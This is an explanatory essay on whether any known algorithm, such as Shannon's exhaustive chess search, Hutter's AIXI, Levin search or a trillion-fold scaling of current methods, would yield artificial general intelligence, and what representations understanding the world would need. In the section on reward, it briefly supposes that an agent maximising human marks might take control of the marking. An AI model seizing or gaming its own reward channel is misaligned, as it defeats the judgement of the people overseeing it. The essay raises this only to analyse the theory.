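# Whether any known algorithm would yield artificial general intelligence with enough compute, and what data structures understanding the world would need

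## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn and do about the full range of intellectual work that people can. Some researchers who hope to build one think the basic methods already exist and need only more computing power, or "compute". Others think an idea is missing and that no amount of compute would make up for it. They disagree about whether any known algorithm would yield AGI with enough compute and, if none would, about how a machine would have to store its knowledge to understand the world.

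A known algorithm here means a procedure that someone could write as a program today, including its learning rule, objective and data source. "Use deep learning" does not qualify because it leaves these unspecified. We also need to specify how much compute counts as "enough", because the answer depends on the amount, as the history of computer chess shows.

### Chess, from Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in the *Southern Literary Messenger* of April 1836 that a man must be hiding inside. He was right, but he also thought he could prove a priori that no machine could play chess. In a passage that the website History of Information reprints, he compared chess with the calculating engine of Charles Babbage. Each step in a calculation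 follows necessarily from the one before, so Poe could imagine gears carrying it out, but in chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent's choices keep interrupting the machine's course.

He had seen that branching makes chess hard, but not that a machine could work through the branches. Claude Shannon (1950) explained how in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The machine lists every legal move in the present position, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. The games must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backward, keeping the best result for White wherever White is to move and the best for Black wherever Black is. Once the marks reach the present position, they show which moves are safe. The opponent's will is no obstacle,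 because the machine has already listed every move the opponent could choose.

Nobody will ever run this program. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side has 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give a number closer to 10^106. A program like this is an unbounded solution, meaning one that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer.

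Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. He thought a true machine would always win, since the principle that won one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur, and it is one for any machine with limited time to compute its moves, a limit Poe did not consider. With unlimited compute, though, Poe was nearly right, because a program that searched every possible continuation would never lose a game that it could win or draw.

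For real computers, Shannon proposed cutting the tree off after a few moves and scoring the positions there with a rough formula. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth. The program then works backward as before, with scores in place of wins and losses. In his illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies to the three moves leave White at +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first.

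IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second, roughly 200 times the rate of the machine that Shannon had imagined. Faster hardware therefore supplied about two of the hundred or more factors of ten that separate Shannon's exhaustive program from a playable one. Nearly all of the rest came from not examining most of the tree of possible moves. One method, alpha–beta pruning, drops a move as soon as the program finds a reply that makes it worse than a move already examined. In Shannon's illustration, the first move is worth +1 to White and one reply to the second move leaves White at −7, so the program can drop the second move without checking the other replies. If the program examines moves in a good order, pruning reduces the number of positions to about its square root without changing the answer. Deep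 Blue also had an evaluation function with some 8,000 parts, which its builders tuned on thousands of master games. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the then champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while evaluating only 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate.

Poe could not have written a chess program at all, Shannon could write a hopelessly inefficient one, and the Deep Blue team could write one that moved within tournament time. These are three different states of knowledge. Someone who can write no program is confused about what the work consists of, and better hardware doesn't help because there is nothing to run on it. An unbounded solution clears up that confusion, but we learn little from it about how far off the practical program is (47 years, for chess) or what it will look like. In chess, the inefficient program and the practical one both search a tree. In sorting,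 the two methods have less in common. One could sort 20 names by trying every possible order until one came out alphabetical, with about 2.4 × 10^18 orders to try. A good sorting method needs fewer than a hundred comparisons and doesn't search through the possible orders.

A good part of the argument about AGI is an argument over which of these states we are in.

### What counts as AGI

Shannon hoped that work on chess would help solve other problems, such as translation, military decisions and the orchestration of melodies. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the "general" in AGI marks the contrast with such machines. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg proposed the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Researchers have since defined AGI in different ways, so a machine may qualify under one definition but not another.

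Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt psychologists' tests of people to measure ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and average the results into a score from 0 to 100%. The systems of 2025 did not meet the standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes their profile as jagged, with high scores on knowledge and critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. An average can hide such a deficit. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90%, even though it would remember nothing from the previous day's work. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter score, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another.

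Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework of 2023 treats general intelligence as a continuum and rates systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, so AGI need not arrive on a single day. In the same year, Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 because it solved novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. François Chollet had already objected to this kind of inference in 2019. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmark scores measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason.

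This matters for the question about compute because, if AGI is a level of performance, a laboratory can approach it by paying for more practice on more tasks. In Chollet's view, skill gained through such practice is weak evidence of intelligence, and the better measure is sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Defining AGI as a system that can *learn and do* the work falls between these views. Under that definition, a machine that did every existing job but needed a year of retraining for each new one would not qualify.

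Definitions also differ over whether the system must act on its own. The psychological tests don't measure autonomous action. A separate measure, the time horizon, comes closer to doing so. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

### The parts of present systems

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer trains the network by running an example through the formula, measuring the error in the output, and shifting every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is a network design in which the calculation at each position in a text can draw on other positions according to their relevance. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually a transformer, that its developers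 train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of by imitation. The model produces attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Scaling means increasing compute, data and model size without changing the basic method.

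Search means generating candidates (moves, plans, programs, designs) and keeping those that score best. The chess computer Deep Blue relied mostly on search. Search is easily combined with learning. Current chess engines such as Leela Chess Zero search using a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, to evaluate positions.

A representation is the form in which a system stores what it knows, and it determines what the system can easily look up, combine and change. Shannon's paper gives two examples. The first is a dictionary of chess that lists the correct move for every possible position. It would make search during play unnecessary, but it would need about 10^43 entries, and changing one rule of chess could make any of them wrong. The second is the game of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another,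 and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, and each column contains two ones, so the player about to move is in a losing position, which can be seen without looking ahead. Decimal notation doesn't show this pattern. One way to put the question about data structures is to ask whether some representation would do for the world at large what binary does for Nim.

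A world model is a representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. The rules of chess provide a chess program with a perfect model of the game.

### Compute and its three budgets

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total used to set a model's weights, and running compute is what the finished model uses each time it works. Deep Blue did its heavy computation during the game, whereas an LLM requires a huge amount of computation in training and may then use additional compute on each hard problem. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed rather than a total, and comparisons between brains and computers often confuse the two.

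Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks these figures. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest for AI, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. The last column below shows how long that data centre would need for each computation at its full rated speed, which no real training run achieves.

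| Training run | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Time at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10^23 | 0 | about a minute |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 | 4 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 3.7 | 4 days |
| Hypothetical: a trillion times GPT-3 | 10^35 | 12 | 2.3 million years |
| Hypothetical: a rerun of evolution | 10^41 | 18 | 2.3 trillion years |

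Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's overview, which includes data from July 2026. Developers publish little, so there may well have been larger ones. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a speculative estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a more recent model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Even if that is right, it exceeds Grok 4's total by less than half an order of magnitude.

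The published figures are themselves estimates. Epoch AI calculates them from a model's size and data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. Where it has neither, it infers them from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. That error hardly matters when the gaps are eight or more orders of magnitude. A more important limitation is that the figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives the example of GPT-5, whose development probably took more compute than its predecessor's when experiments are included. The table therefore leaves out the compute needed to find an algorithm.

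"Enough compute" can mean three different budgets. The unlimited budget has no bound, and Shannon's exhaustive program belongs in this category. The physical budget is what the laws of physics might allow, and it is smaller than people tend to assume. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a processor that had checked a million variations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 10^103 of Shannon's 10^120 variations. The affordable budget is what a laboratory can buy.

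No known law of physics forbids training runs of 10^35 or 10^41 FLOP, but no laboratory could pay for one. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run of 10^35 FLOP would come in about twelve years and one of 10^41 in about twenty. But the New Carlisle data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and at its efficiency, completing a run of 10^35 FLOP in a year would take several hundred times the electricity the world now generates. Unless chips improve enormously, the trend will stop well short of that. An argument that 10^35 FLOP would produce AGI can therefore be sound without showing whether AGI will arrive in the next decade.

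### Data and an objective

An algorithm and compute are enough for chess because the rules supply the other two inputs, data and an objective. Shannon chose the game partly because its rules define both the allowed moves and the goal. A computer can use the rules to generate as many legal positions as it has time for, and checkmate is a goal that nobody needs to interpret.

Outside games, both inputs are scarce. No set of rules generates the next state of an economy or a cell, so a system has to learn from records, experiments or a simulation that somebody has built. The records are finite. The LessWrong post projects a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 that could use 4.5 times as much data as will be available. The objective is even harder to supply. Predicting the next word of a text is precise and easy to score, but it is a different goal from finding a true theory or a good policy,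 and extra compute does not remove that difference. For example, a search through every possible theory of ageing is useless without a way to tell which one is good.

More data does not make up for weaker methods either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model and yet did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspected that it lacked their improvements in technique. Anyone who claims that a known algorithm would suffice should therefore say where its data would come from and what would score its attempts, as well as how many FLOP it would need.

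### Six positions

Some of the positions on this question are compatible because they assume different amounts of compute. One view is that unlimited compute would be enough, since a short program such as AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent, would show general intelligence on an unbounded computer. A stronger claim is that the methods of 2020 would be enough with a trillion times the compute of 2020, largely because searches on that scale could find what nobody knows how to design. Proponents of scaling expect laboratories to reach AGI with compute they can buy and roughly the networks and training methods they use now. Others believe that a learning algorithm is still missing, and point to the brain, which learns from far less data and, by common estimates, uses no more compute than laboratories already own. A fifth group thinks the right data structures are missing, because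 a network's weights hold knowledge in a form that is hard to inspect, recombine and revise. Still others argue that no learning algorithm could be enough, either because the task is too large for any feasible computation or because human understanding is not a kind of computation.

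## The view that unlimited compute would suffice

Shannon's exhaustive chess program is given the rules of chess, but outside games a machine would have to work out what sort of world it is in and then decide what to do. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent, AIXI, that does both, assuming unlimited computation. Hutter (2003) claims in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there are strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. If he is right, AIXI's one-line definition specifies everything AGI needs except the computer to run it.

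Hutter thought unlimited computation would make chess trivial, but not AI as a whole. Driving a car, for example, would still be hard because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. He offered AIXI as the missing problem statement, together with a solution. He was trying to move AI from Poe's position on chess, with no solution even in principle, to Shannon's, with a solution that needed only enough computation.

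### Predicting with every program at once

The older half of AIXI is a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. He wanted to predict the next bit of a sequence while knowing nothing about its source, so he treated every computer program as a hypothesis about what that source was. A program that prints 010101 forever represents the hypothesis that the sequence alternates. Another program computes the binary digits of π, and a much longer one might simulate the weather.

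The programs need a machine to run on. Solomonoff used a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. He gave each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. That is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so short programs dominate, but even an absurdly long one keeps a little. The probability of seeing a string x is the sum of the weights of the programs that would print it:

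ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over every program p whose output begins with x

Learning then consists of deleting every program that would have printed a different bit from the one that arrives. The remaining programs keep their weights. Suppose only three programs matter. "Repeat 0" is 3 bits long, "repeat 01" is 4 and "repeat 01011" is 7. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/128, and the table shows each program's share of the total weight as the bits arrive.

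| Bits seen so far | "repeat 0" | "repeat 01" | "repeat 01011" | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 32% | 4% | 100% |
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| 01 | out | 89% | 11% | 100% |
| 0101 | out | 89% | 11% | 89% |
| 01011 | out | out | 100% | 100% |

The longest program was the right one, and the predictor made two mistakes, at the second and fifth bits. With all programs included, the predictor never makes more mistakes than there are bits in the shortest program that prints the sequence, a bound that Leike and Hutter (2015) mention in passing in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A mistake means that at least half of the surviving weight was on the wrong bit, so each mistake at least halves the total. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below the weight of the correct program, which is never deleted. If that program has 1,000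 bits, the total can halve at most 1,000 times, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff proved that the predicted probabilities converge on the true ones, provided some program can compute the true ones.

This is extreme sample efficiency, achieved entirely through compute. Hutter thought it fair to say that the problem of predicting sequences had been solved, computation aside.

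### From predicting to acting

A predictor only watches. Hutter's agent takes turns with its world. In cycle t it outputs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a number, the reward rₜ. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts, so each one also gives the results of actions the agent has not tried. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the next m cycles. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the rule in one line, here in slightly simplified notation:

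action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(eₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that reproduces all the percepts so far, given the actions so far, and then prints a particular possible future. This sum is Solomonoff's weight for that future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. The alternating Σ and max signs work backward from the last cycle to the present. Each Σ sums over the percepts the world might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent would have seen by then. "Arg max" means that the agent outputs the action with the highest total. It repeats the whole calculation in the next cycle.

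AIXI replaces the opponent's best reply in Shannon's program with a weighted average, and the rules of chess with every possible set of rules.

Suppose the agent in the example above has seen 0101 and can bet on the next bit. A correct bet on 0 earns a reward of 1, and a correct bet on 1 earns 10. The expected rewards are 0.89 and 10 × 0.11, or about 1.1, so the agent bets on 1 even though it considers 0 much more likely. With a longer horizon, it would also count the value of information, so an action that earns no immediate reward could be the best choice if the next percept would distinguish between two programs that still fit its observations.

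Hutter proved that the agent's predictions converge on the truth for the actions it takes. He did not prove that the agent ends up acting well, and his paper states AIXI's universal optimality as a claim that he expects to hold. No agent could act well in every world. In one world the left-hand door might lead to full reward forever and the right-hand door to none, and in another it might be the other way round. Whichever door an agent tries first, in one of these worlds it loses all future reward before it has learned anything.

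### How unlimited the computer would have to be

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program, an environment that runs the first to predict AIXI's next action. This environment gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever after the first time it does something else. AIXI follows its own policy, so it gets no reward, and the expected value of continuing falls towards zero. But because the environment is a program, AIXI gives it a positive weight from the start, and nothing the agent sees ever counts against it. The expected value of departing from the policy therefore always stays above some fixed positive amount. Eventually AIXI must depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

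Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a succession of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless future, is not, at least on some reference machines. One obstacle is that the agent may have to recognise an exact tie between two actions, and another is that the original formula counts only futures that never end. Leike and Hutter make the agent limit computable by accepting any action within a small margin of the best and by also counting rewards in futures that end.

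"Unlimited compute" can therefore mean either a finite computer of any size or a machine that finishes infinitely many steps. AIXI needs the second, so it isn't a known algorithm, but Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, is one. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate that comes with a proof that it isn't too high. Hutter argued that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits on length and time.

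It takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. For l = 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301. The imaginary universe-sized computer that examined about 10^103 chess variations could make one decision with l of about 340 bits, or 43 characters, if each program took a single step.

### Levin search

AIXItl wastes most of its time on bad programs because it gives every program the same amount of time. In 1973, Leonid Levin had published a better way to divide the time for problems whose answers are quick to check. One such problem is finding the factors of a large number, which is hard even though the answer can be checked quickly by multiplying them.

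Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and checks their output. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each program gets twice as many steps in the next phase. The search stops at the first answer that passes the check.

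*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) states that the search takes at most about 2^ℓ × T, where ℓ is the length in bits of the best program for the job and T is the time it takes, including the check. The search doesn't require anyone to know which program is best or why it works. If the best program takes one second, the search will find it within about a million seconds (12 days) if it is 20 bits long, and within about 35,000 years if it is 40 bits long.

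The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so theorists who consider only how running time grows with problem size can call Levin search optimal. In 2002 Hutter replaced the factor with 5 for programs that come with a proof of what they compute and how long they take. The full bound, which Chedid gives, is still exponential in the length of the proof, because one of the added terms doubles with every bit. Guided forms of program search have since solved some of the visual puzzles known as ARC, but they rely on guidance to find programs that would otherwise require the exhaustive search behind the factor 2^ℓ.

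### An approximation that ran

In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg wrote that attempts to turn these theories into practical methods had produced "a mere shadow" of the originals. Veness and colleagues then built the first approximation to AIXI that an ordinary computer could run, replacing both of AIXI's infinite parts. Their agent learned with a mixture of trees that predict the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits, instead of a mixture of all programs. It also sampled futures at random from its own model instead of searching the full tree of futures. It typically drew a few hundred to some thousands of samples per decision, with more for the promising actions.

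The same agent learned eight small tasks without being told the rules of any. In Tiger, it stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. It can listen for a small penalty, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the best possible average against a perfect first player is 1/18 of a chip per round, and the agent reached it. The table lists what the agent needed to play each task at or near the optimum on an eight-core workstation.

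| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In a version of Pacman where the player sees only its immediate surroundings, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets the player eat them.

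Veness and colleagues showed that the theory could guide a working design, which had been in doubt. But half a million cycles is a lot of experience for a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, and their agent had lost the ideal agent's extreme sample efficiency and its generality. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, because no tree over the last few dozen bits predicts those well without a prohibitive amount of experience. Once trees had replaced the programs, the trees determined what the agent could learn. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) describes a later system that keeps the general plan but changes the representation. Its designers can describe situations in logical terms and so put in background knowledge.

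### A bad reference machine can ruin the agent

The length of a program depends on the language. "Repeat 01" takes 4 bits on one machine and might take 400 on another, and Solomonoff's weights change accordingly. This does little harm to prediction, because a program for one machine runs on any other with a translator in front of it. Changing the machine therefore adds at most the translator's length in bits to the number of mistakes.

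Hutter hoped that something similar would hold for action, but Leike and Hutter showed that it doesn't. For any policy, such as doing nothing, they can choose a reference machine that gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it departs. An AIXI agent with this prior follows the policy, and so never refutes the hypothesis, because only a departure could do that. They call this a dogmatic prior. Penalizing every ordinary hypothesis by ten bits is enough to make the agent follow the policy as long as doing so promises more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward, even if another action would in fact earn the maximum.

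The same paper shows that Pareto optimality, which Hutter had earlier proved for AIXI, does not distinguish it from any other agent. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. For any agent, however foolish, some computable world rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else, so every agent is Pareto optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the bounded agent, AIXItl, is also vulnerable, by constructing a prior that stops it from acting at all.

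One reply is that these machines are contrived to fail, and that an ordinary programming language would contain no such trap. This is plausible, but nobody has managed to define what makes a machine natural. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. A second reply is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a remedy, in which the agent occasionally draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. Exploration breaks the dogma because the agent eventually tries the forbidden action. But some forbidden actions should be avoided, and Leike and Hutter note that one such agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

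AIXI is therefore not optimal in any sense that is both interesting and independent of the machine it runs on. The claim relevant to the question of compute is weaker. It is that, with a sensible language and some exploration, the agent would learn to do about everything that people can. This seems likely, but it has not been proved.

### An agent outside its world, with a reward from somewhere

Hutter models the agent and its world as two machines that exchange only actions and percepts, and neither can reach the other's memory. A real computer, however, is part of the world it acts on. It warms the room, somebody can unplug it, and its actions might damage its memory. AIXI cannot fully represent a world that contains it, because its hypotheses include only worlds that a program could generate, and no program can compute AIXI. AIXItl cannot fully represent a world that contains it either,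 because simulating AIXItl takes far more than the t steps it allows any of its programs.

People can't fully simulate themselves either, and they manage with a rough idea of what a fall from a ladder would do to them. AIXI could likewise learn that blows to its casing are followed by garbled percepts. It could not learn from a fatal blow, though, and how it treats its own end depends on details of its definition. Leike and Hutter describe a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other gives almost no reward and is followed by an eternity of zeros. AIXI in its original form takes the second, because its formula ignores any future that stops. These problems are not a very serious objection to the claim about unlimited compute, since a computer of unlimited size could not be inside our universe anyway. They matter more to someone who wants to use AIXI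 as a blueprint for a real machine.

The reward is a harder problem. Hutter expected people to supply it, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but the formula takes the number as given and includes no method for choosing it. If a person marks the agent's theories of ageing, the agent will maximise the marks, whether by finding a good theory, finding a persuasive one or taking control of the marking. A defender can answer that this is a problem with the agent's goals, not its abilities, and that people who can recognise good work could train it as they train students. I think that is right, but training it this way makes the human judge part of the algorithm, and unlimited compute would not improve that person's judgement.

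Unlimited compute would not supply experience either. If two theories of ageing fit every observation made so far, AIXI will give more weight to the shorter one and can calculate the value of an experiment that would distinguish them. But if the experiment uses mice, AIXI still has to wait for them to grow old before it gets the result.

### Whether so wasteful a solution teaches anything

Someone could accept everything proved in the theory and still doubt that it helps us build an intelligent system. AIXI might be like sorting a list by trying every order, which works in principle but doesn't show how to sort efficiently.

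AIXI's defenders mostly grant that it is not a practical design. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but must be understood before a student tackles anything messier. Veness and colleagues treat it as a standard of correct behaviour, like the rule in game theory of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Such a standard is useful because it separates questions that researchers usually conflate, such as what to believe, what to do, and how to compute either in time. Because the agent can average over interruptions from the world, the standard also counters the view, held by Poe, that such interruptions make the task impossible in principle.

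But the standard does not show how to find a good program without trying the bad ones, which is most of the problem. The record so far is less encouraging than it was in chess. The approximation described above kept the outline of AIXI, but its results came from tree-based prediction and sampled search, two techniques that other people had developed for other purposes.

### Why AIXI needs no data structures

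AIXI keeps its knowledge as a plain list of everything it has done and seen. It has no index, concepts, map or store of earlier conclusions. If it needs the law of gravity, it has to find it again every cycle by running every program against the whole list. The programs that fit the list will have plenty of structure inside them, since a short program that predicts the planets presumably contains something like a law of gravity. But the agent never has to extract the useful part of a program and reuse it elsewhere. In Nim, it would not need to write the pile sizes in binary, because it can look ahead to the end of every game.

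With unlimited compute, a machine could store its knowledge in any form. Data structures are useful because they save time, so the choice among them matters only when time is limited.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) make the same point about learning in general. They consider tasks in which a program can check a proposed answer, such as a proof or a piece of code with tests. A machine with unlimited time doesn't need to learn anything to solve these tasks, because it can try every possible answer until one passes. Experience can shorten the search. Levin's bound is 2^ℓ × T, where ℓ is the length of the solving program in whatever language the searcher uses. A searcher that has already solved related problems can keep the useful pieces and refer to them by short names, so the next solution takes fewer bits to write. If experience cuts a 40-bit program to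 20 bits, the 35,000-year wait in the earlier example becomes 12 days.

They prove that the largest possible speed-up, counted in doublings, equals the information that the past data and the solution have in common, where information means the length of the shortest description. Twenty shared bits therefore allow a speed-up of at most 2^20. The number of doublings can never exceed the complexity of the process that produced the data, so a very simple world would leave little to learn from experience, and steady gains from more training data need a source whose complexity is in effect unbounded. They take human writing to be such a source, based on a conjecture about how texts share information.

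Achille and Soatto warn against measuring progress by accuracy alone. As a model gets larger and has more time, it can raise its scores by trying more possibilities with less and less insight. In the limit it becomes what they call a savant, able to solve anything by brute force without having learned anything. They would instead measure how much the error falls per unit of time or compute. AIXI would come last by that measure, although it makes the best predictions of any machine yet defined.

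## The view that a trillion times more compute would suffice

The claim that unlimited compute would yield AGI doesn't specify an amount, so it is of little use for judging whether AGI is close. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered a specific amount. He imagined that every computer had magically become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and that AI researchers had otherwise carried on as they did. OpenAI would then have used about 10^35 FLOP on GPT-3 instead of about 10^23. He asked what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had, and how likely it was that some of it would have transformed the world.

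Even 10^35 steps are too few to search by trying every program. Levin search could reach programs of at most about 116 bits, or 14 characters of text, and only if they finished in a single step. Kokotajlo's projects therefore have to rely on learning, or at least on guided search.

### Five ways to spend 10^35 FLOP

OmegaStar would be a larger version of AlphaStar, a network that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft using about 10^23 FLOP. AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters (its adjustable weights) as a honeybee has synapses. Kokotajlo imagines making it ten million times bigger, roughly the size of a human brain, and estimates that it would match AlphaStar's play after at most 10^30 FLOP of training. Training it similarly on each of the 30,000 games on the online store Steam would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The rest of the compute would be used to train it to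 predict text, images and video from the internet and to converse with billions of people. He hopes that a network this large would learn skills that carry over from one game to another.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a transformer of 10^17 parameters, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3 has, trained on 10^17 pieces of video, audio and text. The public writes a library of functions for it, such as one that checks a factual claim, and the model learns to call these functions and write new ones. A function can split a task into parts, give each part to another copy of the model and combine the results, so a large enough group of copies works like an office. Kokotajlo then lets 50,000 such offices compete, each making 100 million calls to the model, and breeds from the best for 50,000 generations. This takes about 10^35 FLOP if each call handles a single token (a word or part of a word). One commenter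 pointed out that real calls would need more tokens, so there would have to be fewer offices or generations.

In Crystal Nights, named after a short story, programmers restart evolution. They fill a simulated planet with simple creatures, give them a genetic code for their bodies and minds, and let them compete for up to a billion simulated years.

Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. An evolutionary search had designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft and worked much better than the contractor's design. With a trillion times more compute, engineers could make each simulation a million times more detailed and still test 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations.

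Kokotajlo's Neuromorph proposal is to make a rough copy of a brain by scanning it and filling in at random whatever the scan missed, then run the copy for a simulated year and see whether it learns anything. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a fairly realistic description of a neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second for each neuron. A whole brain would therefore take about 10^17 FLOP/s, and a simulated year somewhat less than 10^25 FLOP. Kokotajlo's compute budget covers ten billion of these years, or 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

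Compute alone doesn't supply data or an objective, and the projects differ in where they get them.

| Project | Source of data | What scores the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Video games and the internet | Game results and errors in prediction |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Recorded video, audio and text | Errors in prediction, then an evaluation that Kokotajlo leaves open |
| Crystal Nights | A simulated planet | Survival and reproduction |
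| Skunkworks | Engineering simulations | Simulated performance of each design |
| Neuromorph | A brain scan and a simulated body | Signs of intelligence, which he also leaves open |

Amp(GPT-7) and Neuromorph both need a way to decide which candidates deserve to reproduce, and they need it for billions of candidates.

### Kokotajlo's 90%

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this world at 90%. His own reasoning gave him 99%, which he lowered to allow for other people's disagreement and for things he hadn't thought of. By transformative AI he meant AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so the 90% is not a probability of AGI. Skunkworks might transform the world by making weapons or tiny machines easy to design, although nothing in it could learn a new job, and an AGI that cost too much to run might transform very little. For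 OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), though, whether the system would be transformative and whether it would be AGI are nearly the same question.

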